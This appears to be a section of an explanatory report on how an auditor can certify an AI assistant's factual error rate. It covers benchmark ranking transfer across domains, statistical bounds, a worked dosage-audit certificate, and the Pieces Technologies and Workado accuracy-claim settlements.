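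Error rates can also differ within a single source of questions. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated new questions from Wikipedia articles. The average error rate was 31.7% when the answer was a number or statistic, but below 9% when it was a year or a historical period. Doses and legal notice periods are numbers, but the answers to many other legal questions are not.

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) reports a test of 58 models in which differences between items accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores and differences between models for 0.41%. The test rates imaginative writing as well as hallucination, so these shares may not apply to factual questions, but they show that a result can depend far more on the question than on the model.

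### Rankings

Studies of rank transfer often report *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

Deniz and colleagues compared the ranking of models on their new questions with rankings from three older tests. They tested 24 models, but the number of pairs they report implies that these correlations used 20. Kendall's τ was 0.695 with SimpleQA and 0.653 with TriviaQA, both tests of general knowledge. With TruthfulQA it was 0.289, which is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. If there were no ties, about 85% of model pairs were in the same order on the new test as on SimpleQA, and about 64% were in the same order as on TruthfulQA.

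A τ of 0.695 is high for these data. Three separately generated versions of the new test had an average τ of only about 0.74 with one another, so SimpleQA predicted the ranking almost as well as another version of the same test would have. The versions ranked models differently partly because 22 of the 24 models scored between 82% and 93%, which left many pairs too close to order reliably. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a τ of 0.88 between two sets of maths problems, and about 0.62 to 0.71 between a third set and the other maths tests.

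The scores themselves did not carry over from the older hallucination tests to the new one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 64.2% on the older tests combined and 89.1% on the new one, while GPT-5 scored 83.9% and 92.9%. The gap between the two models was almost 20 points on the older tests and less than four on the new one.

SimpleQA, TriviaQA and the new test each mix many subjects, so their agreement shows that a ranking stays similar when the questions change, but not whether it does when the subject changes. The most useful source on changes of subject is AA-Omniscience, in which Jackson and colleagues ranked 36 models on 6,000 specialist questions covering 42 topics in six domains. They used a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so abstentions count as zero.

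| Domain | Model with the highest net score |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that buyers should choose a model for its results in their own domain. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came 16th overall but seventh in science. The same table is also evidence that rankings carry over between domains to some extent. If the six rankings were unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 36 models would lead three or more domains would be between 1% and 2%.

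Some of the differences in rank could be due to chance. With about 1,000 questions per domain, the net score of a model like Claude 4.1 Opus has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and its overall score was only 4.8. Jackson and colleagues found that scores barely changed over ten repeated runs, but those runs reused the same questions, so they don't measure the error that comes from the choice of questions. The researchers also warn that the 600 questions they have published are too few for reliable results by domain.

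Scores have risen a great deal since that paper. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an edition from October 2026 that dropped questions most models had mastered, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions have a correlation of 0.991, as expected when both sets come from the same mix of subjects. The domain results use a separate scale for each domain, running from the worst model to the best, so they allow comparisons between models within law but don't show whether a model errs more often in law than in health.

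Rankings agree much less when the type of task changes. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on the four parts of their FACTS suite, which cover questions about images, questions answered from memory, answers based on a supplied document, and questions that require a web search. Their published scores give these values:

| Pair of tasks | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Images and memory | 0.43 |
| Images and documents | 0.41 |
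| Memory and documents | 0.18 |
| Memory and search | 0.14 |
| Documents and search | 0.09 |
| Images and search | −0.09 |

If there were no real relationship, τ across 15 models would have a standard error of about 0.19, so only the first two values are clearly above zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on documents and second on memory, but 13th on search. Several models had nearly equal search scores, and chance differences between them would lower τ somewhat. The scores measure accuracy, so a model loses points for declining to answer as well as for answering falsely. Even so, a buyer should not assume that a model that recalls facts well is also good at finding them.

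### Thresholds

A detector of false answers scores each answer, and the system flags those above a threshold. Cherif tested six detectors on the 600 answers described earlier. For each detector, he chose the threshold that worked best on one test and applied it to the others. He measured success with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flagged answers that are false (precision) with the share of false answers that the detector flags (recall), and runs from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over the six detectors. The last row, calculated from the share of false answers, shows what a system would score by flagging every answer.

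| Where the threshold comes from | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No threshold: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that the apparent success of transferring thresholds between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA means little. If p is the share of false answers, flagging every answer as false gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.96 on TruthfulQA. The transferred thresholds scored slightly lower than that on one test and much lower on the other. Cherif attributes the pattern mainly to the difference in how common false answers are, and recommends setting a separate threshold for each domain.

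The same difference would undermine conformal factuality. Suppose a company calibrated a filter on the 200 ARC-Challenge answers with a 90% target, treating each answer as a single claim. Only five of those answers are false, so the filter would delete nothing, as with the 500 dosage answers. It would also delete nothing on TruthfulQA, where only 14 of the 200 answers are true, so 7% of the answers would be correct instead of the 90% the company promised. A filter calibrated on TruthfulQA would probably delete many correct answers to the school science questions in ARC-Challenge.

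A company could choose the threshold that catches 90% of false answers in one domain, which doesn't depend on how common errors are. The threshold would carry over to a new domain if false answers there received similar scores, but Cherif's results give little reason to expect that. One detector uses a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. On TruthfulQA, a false answer had a 62% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a true one. On Natural Questions the chance was 41%, which is worse than random guessing. Overall, three of the six detectors tended to give true answers more suspicious scores than false ones, and Cherif had to reverse their scores before comparing them.

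The figures are imprecise, especially for ARC-Challenge, where every estimate of a detector's performance depends on five false answers. The detectors might also work better on larger models. Some labels may be wrong too, since Valjakka and colleagues showed that automatic labels can badly misjudge true answers. Even with better labels, a threshold would still depend on both the error rate and the meaning of the scores, and either can change with the domain.

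### Counting domains instead of questions

When an auditor predicts the error rate in a new domain, her sample size is the number of domains she has tested. Suppose that a model's true error rate varies between domains with a standard deviation of s. She tests K domains with n questions in each, and uses the average as her prediction for a new one. If the domains are independent draws from one population, the variance of her prediction error is

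s² × (1 + 1/K) + v / (K × n),

where v is the average variance of a single graded answer. More questions reduce only the last term. If s is five percentage points, unlimited questions in one domain still leave a typical error of 7.1 points. Six domains bring it down to 5.4, and no number of domains can bring it below 5. An auditor who has tested only one domain can't estimate s either, so she doesn't know how large her error is likely to be.

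She can get a guarantee from exchangeability without knowing s. Suppose the K tested domains and the new one are exchangeable, and rank all K + 1 by their true error rates. Every order is equally probable, so the new domain has a probability of 1/(K + 1) of being the worst, or less if there are ties. Therefore

P(new domain's error rate ≤ worst tested error rate) ≥ K / (K + 1).

| Domains tested | Probability that a new domain is no worse than the worst tested |
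|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 86% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

The dosage audit covers one domain, so without other information there is an even chance that the assistant errs no more often on tenancy law than on doses. For a 95% chance that its error rate on tenancy law is no higher than the highest rate she has measured, the auditor needs results from 19 domains.

This is the conformal argument again, applied to domains instead of questions, and it has the same weaknesses. The 95% is an average over the choice of tested domains. If the auditor draws 19 domains independently from a very large population, there is a 38% chance that more than 5% of all domains are worse than the worst one she tested. She would need to test 59 domains to reduce that chance to 5%. The ceiling may also be too high to be useful. For HalluScan's three tests, the formula gives a ceiling of 93% on the error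 rate of a fourth, and that ceiling holds with a probability of only 75%.

The formula uses true error rates and so ignores sampling error within each domain, but the auditor has only estimates. Suppose she asks 500 questions in each of six domains, and the worst result is 45 errors, or 9%. The exact 95% upper bound for that domain is about 11.4%. The new domain may be worse than all six, with a probability of up to 1/7, or the upper bound for the truly worst domain may be too low, with a probability of up to 5%. She can therefore claim a ceiling of 11.4% on the new domain with a probability of about 81%.

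A more serious problem is that test designers seldom pick domains at random. Jackson and colleagues chose six domains that together account for 44% of US wages and in which many people already use language models. Zhang and colleagues used only encyclopedia entries with at least 500,000 views, and kept only domains that yielded more than 500 questions. Developers may train their models most on popular subjects, and a company seeking a certificate would prefer to submit domains its assistant handles well. In either case, the worst domain is more likely to be untested than the formula implies.

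The count also depends on what the auditor calls a domain. Counting AA-Omniscience as 42 topics instead of six domains would raise the probability from 86% to 98% with no new questions. Topics within law probably resemble one another more than they resemble medicine, so 42 related topics contain less information than 42 unrelated ones. An auditor could reach 19 domains by dividing medicine into 19 specialities, but the results would provide little evidence about tenancy law.

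The shared difficulties in FactualBench suggest that the argument can also be applied across models. Suppose other auditors have tested 19 comparable assistants on both doses and tenancy law, and recorded how much higher each one's error rate was on tenancy law. If the new assistant is exchangeable with those 19, there is at least a 95% probability that its own increase is no larger than the largest of theirs. This method requires only one other domain but many models. It fails if the new assistant's developer tuned it for doses and the other developers did not do the same.

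### Causes that several domains could share

If one underlying trait made a model truthful in every domain, the case for transfer would be stronger than the number of domains suggests. General knowledge may be such a trait. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly, and the larger models in FactualBench also tended to do better. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compares two tasks across 14 models. The models that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese were also better at locating false passages in other texts, with a correlation of 0.83. The paper suggests that this is because both tasks depend on remembering facts.

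The other candidate is a trained habit of abstaining. A model that reliably recognised when it did not know something could have a low error rate even in a domain where it knew little. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions falsely. Grok 4 answered 39% correctly and about 39% falsely. In the October 2026 edition, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions falsely.

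Some evidence supports a general mechanism behind such a habit. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues suggesting that a single boundary within a model's internal activity separates true statements from false ones across tasks and domains. The paper uses this boundary to measure confidence when training a model to abstain.

Experiments on training give mixed support to the idea that truthfulness carries over between domains. Zhang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Baichuan families to prefer their own correct answers to short questions over their own incorrect ones. They report that this improved results on FactualBench and on six other tests, including tests of skills other than factuality. Earlier methods, which trained models on open-ended requests such as biographies, made the models worse at some other factual tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found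 that one of their models could answer many more questions correctly in every domain when it had eight varied attempts. Some of its errors therefore came from failing to use information it had learned, and training in one domain might correct that fault in others.

Abstention cannot explain the agreement between rankings in SSP-Bench. The models declined only 2.3% of questions on average, and leaving abstentions out of the score barely changed the ranking (τ = 0.934), so the agreement must come mostly from knowledge. A model's habit of abstaining may depend on its instructions. Jackson and colleagues told every model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, which most users don't do.

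A model can also have a low average error rate but do badly in one domain. If the six AA-Omniscience domains were equally large, Gemini 4 Argon could have an error rate of up to 24% in one of them and still average 4%. Abstaining helps only when the model's confidence reliably indicates whether its answers in that domain are right. Abstaining would not have prevented the answer about tetracycline in pregnancy, which Llama3-8B-Instruct gave in whatever order the options appeared.

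A model may know some facts better than others within the same subject. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the scores of 25 models for how well known the people and things in its questions are, because well-known ones appear more often in training data. It also adjusts for the kind of fact, since an album's artist is usually better known than its record label. A model might therefore do well on common medicines and major court cases but badly on rare medicines and local housing rules. How widely people have written about a fact could predict the model's errors better than whether the fact is medical or legal.

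The evidence favours a general factor strong enough to help in choosing between models, at least for questions answered from memory, but it is too weak to certify an error rate. Suppose that error rates on doses and on tenancy law had a correlation of 0.83 across models, as strong as the one between the two Chinese tasks. If the tenancy-law error rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting them from the dose error rates would still leave a typical error of 5.6 points, because √(1 − 0.83²) is about 0.56. In the earlier example, the company could claim an overall error rate below 5% only if its assistant erred on no more than 6.7% of the untested questions. Even if the predicted rate were 3%, the true rate would have roughly a one-in-four chance of exceeding that limit, assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve. The correlation is also uncertain, because with 14 models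 a measured value of 0.83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95.

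## What a certificate can truthfully say

The auditor can't get an error rate for tenancy law from her results on adult doses, but the company still wants a document it can show to customers. A *certificate* is a published statement that a system's error rate is below a stated level under stated conditions. The company could ask her to sign any of the four statements below. Each statement depends on the premises in its own row and in every row above it.

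| Statement | Added premises | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| "3% of the sampled answers were false." | The grader marked all 500 answers correctly | Anyone with the questions, the answers and a sound reference |
| "With 95% confidence, the assistant errs on at most 4.6% of the questions in the adult dosage pool." | The auditor drew the questions independently and at random; the model had not seen them in training; nobody discarded a worse result from an earlier audit | The auditor can vouch for the draw, but only the company knows about the training data and any earlier audits |
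| "The assistant errs on at most 5% of the questions users ask." | Users' dosage questions are no harder than those in the pool; the untested share is known; the error rate on untested questions is below some limit | The company has the logs, but someone would have to grade answers to the untested questions |
| "The assistant is truthful." | A population of questions, a maximum error rate and a definition of "truthful" | Nobody, until the company supplies all three |

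The first statement records what happened, and it would be true even if the auditor had chosen her questions badly. The second is the strongest she can sign after this audit, and she has to take the company's word for two of its premises. She has to refuse the third, because the untested questions allow an error rate of up to 23.7%. The fourth could also lead customers to believe that the assistant never tries to mislead them. A factuality test can't support that belief, because it counts false answers without showing why the model gave them.

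### A certificate for the dosage audit

This is one way to write out the second statement in full. The details are invented.

> From 7 to 18 September 2026, the auditor put 500 questions to the company's assistant, drawn independently and at random from a pool of questions about adult prescription doses that a school of pharmacy wrote in August 2026. The company has declared that it had not seen the pool and that it commissioned no other audit of this version. The assistant ran model version 4.2 at a temperature of 0.3, with the company's standard instructions and without web search, and it answered every question. Two pharmacists graded each answer separately, using the official guidance in force on 1 September 2026. Fifteen answers counted as false because at least one pharmacist found a false claim in them, and both did in 12 of these. With 95% confidence, this version of the assistant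 gives false answers to no more than 4.6% of the questions in the pool. This figure makes no allowance for errors that both pharmacists missed, and users' own questions about adult doses may be harder than those in the pool. Of 1,000 questions drawn at random from the assistant's logs for August 2026, 200 were not about adult doses, and this certificate does not cover such questions because the auditor did not test them. The certificate ends on 31 March 2027, or sooner if the company changes the model, its settings or its instructions, if more than 250 questions in a monthly sample of 1,000 are not about adult doses, or if eight or more answers in a monthly sample of 100 about adult doses are false. If official guidance on a medicine changes, the certificate no longer covers that medicine. Anyone who quotes the 4.6% must add that it applies only to questions about adult doses.

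Using two pharmacists lets the auditor estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first flagged 14 answers and the second flagged 13, with 12 in common, so that together they flagged 15. The second pharmacist caught 12 of the first one's 14, or about 86%. If she catches 86% of all errors, there are about 15.2 errors in total, and the two of them missed about 0.2. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by counting how many marked animals they catch again. The method assumes that the pharmacists miss errors independently, which is optimistic, because a plausible wrong dose that fools one may well fool the other. If they had both missed five errors, the bound would be 5.8% instead of 4.6%.

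The certificate ends when the company changes the model or its settings, because such changes can alter the error rate even if the questions stay the same. When official guidance on a medicine changes, the certificate should drop only that medicine until the auditor can regrade the answers about it. Revisions would be frequent in a pool that covers hundreds of medicines, and a certificate that ended at the first one might last only a few weeks.

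The monthly sample of 100 answers is meant to detect changes that nobody has noticed. If the error rate in service stays at 3%, about 1% of months will have eight or more false answers, so the chance of a false alarm over six months is about 6%. If the rate rises to 10%, the check has a 79% chance of catching it in any one month. If it rises to only 5%, that chance is 13%. A larger sample would detect smaller changes but take longer to grade.

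The last line of the certificate may matter more than the statistics, because most customers will see only the number in an advertisement. Without that line, the company could print "95.4% accurate" on its home page and leave out the doses.

### Pieces Technologies

Regulators have already acted against companies over advertised accuracy figures. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. The investigation concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the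 hospitals.

A rate of 1 per 100,000 is hard to interpret without a unit. If a summary makes 20 claims, one severe error per 100,000 claims is about one per 5,000 summaries. The word "severe" also needs a definition, because a rate that counts only severe errors leaves out milder ones.

Even with a clear unit, supporting such a low rate takes a lot of evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty to sample from. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contained a severe error, someone would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At ten minutes per summary, this would take about 50,000 hours.

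Pieces settled through an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, a written promise that a court approves. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, dates the filing to late August 2024 and summarises its terms, which run through 2029. Pieces must clearly disclose its metrics in its advertising, tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses, and make no false or unsubstantiated statements about accuracy or how it measures accuracy. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate its metrics instead of disclosing what they mean. This alternative is weak from a reader's point of view, because an auditor could confirm a figure that hospitals still don't know how to interpret.

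Texas law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the assurance imposed none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, an assurance of this kind is not an admission of a violation. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The attorney general's press release gives no measured error rate to compare with the advertised one, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the claim was wrong or by how much.

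### Workado

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, over an advertisement that called the detector "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing had put its accuracy on general-purpose content at 53%.

In its complaint, the FTC attributes the gap to a narrow model. Workado had claimed that the 98% applied to all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. But according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the training data consisted of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT.

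For a customer who had only the marketing copy, in effect 100% of questions were untested. Even if the detector was right about 98% of academic texts, its accuracy on an even mix of academic and general text would have been about 75.5%. It apparently failed badly outside its tested domain, which bears on the objection that real systems don't. However, it was a classifier built for one kind of text, and a general assistant may degrade less.

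An FTC official compared the product to a coin toss, but the 53% figure in the commission's analysis is the accuracy on AI-written text from outside academia. A coin toss would flag half of that text and also half of all human writing. A detector that flagged 53% of the AI-written text and no human writing would be useful, so the comparison depends on how often the tool flagged human writing, and the analysis gives no figure for that.

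The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send compliance reports after one year and then annually for three more years. Each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. The version the FTC published for comment had a 20-year term, with some exceptions, and also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

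In that version, the evidence has to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". An auditor can apply the same criteria to a factuality certificate. Quantity corresponds to the sample size and the confidence bound, quality to the grading and how she drew the questions, and timeliness to the expiry date. The order doesn't explicitly require Workado to name the population it tested. But evidence from academic text alone could hardly support a claim about all text, so the company would have to test more widely or claim less.

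### What current rules ask for

The Texas and FTC cases applied general consumer law to claims that companies had already made. Newer rules require accuracy figures or audits in advance, but they don't always require a description of the population that a figure covers.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its levels of accuracy and the metrics used. The first duties for high-risk systems now start to apply in December 2027. Article 15 does not itself require the provider to state what population it tested. Article 13 comes closer by requiring the instructions to give the system's intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect its accuracy. The provider must describe the main characteristics of the test data in its technical documentation, but that documentation is for the authorities, not the public. A regulator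 could therefore learn that an accuracy figure came from questions about adult doses, while a hospital that read only the instructions might not.

In the United States, Illinois has taken up annual audits in SB 315, and California has taken up a registry of auditors in AB 1405. Regular audits would help with expiry, because a new result would replace the old one each year. A registry could help customers find out who stands behind a certificate. But even with both measures, readers won't know which questions an error rate covers unless the audit report names them.

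NIST's 2026 publications on benchmark evaluation and its statistics are non-binding guidance, but they are the most useful of these texts for wording a certificate because they distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a wider population of questions. An auditor who follows them has to say which of the two she is reporting and, if it is the second, name the population.

### One reliability level per task

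A proposal from February 2026 would reduce the certificate to a single number. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, defines a *reliability level* for each pair of a system and a task. The tester asks the system each calibration question ten times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and has a person judge whether the most frequent answer is right. Then

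reliability level = number of questions whose most frequent answer is right / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration questions. Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 such judgments are enough. A buyer who needs 90% reliability would accept only the systems whose level is at least 90%.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 94.6% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
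| Exam questions (MMLU) | 83.4% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% | 85.3% | 84.8% |

GPT-4.1's level ranged over 27 points across five tasks, including 75.4% on film recommendations and 69.9% on programming tasks. Llama 4 Maverick's level is slightly higher than Mistral Small's in maths but much lower on exam questions. A level is therefore meaningful only for a specific task. Even the task's name can mislead, since a company could advertise "96.8% reliability on TruthfulQA" to readers who would take it for a general measure of truthfulness. In that test, GPT-4.1 itself judged which answers were correct.

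Mouzouni describes the level as a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer will be right for new questions. As with conformal factuality, this bound holds only on average over many calibration sets. With n calibration questions, the average level is n/(n + 1) times the true rate. But with 500 questions and a true rate of 97%, a single calibration set gives a level above 97% about 46% of the time.

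According to the paper, with 500 questions the gap between the level and the result on new questions is at most 0.2 percentage points. But in the experiments, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right for 79.8% of the new questions on MMLU, 3.6 points below its level, and for 64.6% on programming tasks, 5.3 points below. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance in samples of 500 and 82, but a confidence bound would have allowed for them.

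| Result of the check | Reliability level | Exact 95% lower bound on the share right |
|---|---|---|
| 485 right out of 500 | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| 47 right out of 50 | 92.2% | 85.2% |

With the 50 judgments that Mouzouni suggests, a system could pass a 90% requirement even though the evidence is compatible with a true rate of about 85%. An auditor issuing a certificate should therefore publish the lower bound, which she can calculate from the same judgments.

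The level also applies to a system that takes the most frequent of ten answers. Mouzouni counts the repeated sampling as part of evaluation, not deployment, but a user who gets a single reply is using a different system. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 was wrong in 6.4% of single replies and 4.6% of answers chosen by frequency.

Within these limits, the level is a reasonable summary for comparing systems on one task. Mouzouni acknowledges that it is an average, which guarantees nothing about a particular hard question, and that it depends on exchangeability. It is no longer valid once the developer updates the model, and a level from a public benchmark does not apply to other kinds of question. Mouzouni advises companies to calibrate on questions from their own domain, which would give them a narrow certificate like the one for adult doses.

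### Whether narrow certificates help

Supporters of narrow certificates can point out that such claims can be refuted. Anyone with the dosage pool and access to the same version of the assistant could repeat the audit, just as independent testers could check Workado's 98%. Nobody could test the claim "the assistant is truthful" this way. A company that lowers its dosage error rate can also point to the improvement, which gives its competitors a reason to follow.

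A company can also extend a certificate one domain at a time. Suppose that questions about children's doses make up half of the untested fifth, and that a second audit gives the same 4.6% bound for them. The ceiling for the whole service then falls from 23.7% to 14.1%, although the risk that at least one of the two bounds is too low rises to as much as 10%. This works well while the missing domains are large. The last few per cent of users' questions may be spread across hundreds of small topics, too many to audit separately, so the auditor would do better to sample all the remaining questions together.

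The main argument against narrow certificates is that people will read them as general approval. A parent who sees a seal on the assistant's home page is unlikely to check whether it covers children's doses. A company can encourage this mistake without saying anything false by placing the seal beside every answer, including those about tenancy law. Developers might also tune their models for the certified domain and neglect the rest, so a service could earn a certificate while getting worse overall.

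The two settlements are weaker evidence for this argument than they may seem, because Pieces and Workado allegedly made claims that were too strong for their evidence. Neither case involved customers who misread an accurate, narrow statement. The disagreement is about how people read such statements, and a regulator could test that directly by showing the dosage certificate to a few hundred hospital buyers and asking what error rate they expect on questions about children. If most answered "about 5%", the wording would have failed, even if its statistics were exact.

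A company can also make its product fit the certificate by having the assistant decline questions that are not about adult doses, since refusals don't count as errors. Suppose the screening misses one in 20 of these questions and the assistant answers all of those falsely. If users' dosage questions are no harder than those in the pool, the ceiling on the error rate for the whole service is 0.8 × 4.6% + 1%, or about 4.7%. Once an auditor had measured how many questions get past the screening, the company could claim an error rate below 5%, but almost a fifth of users' questions would go unanswered.
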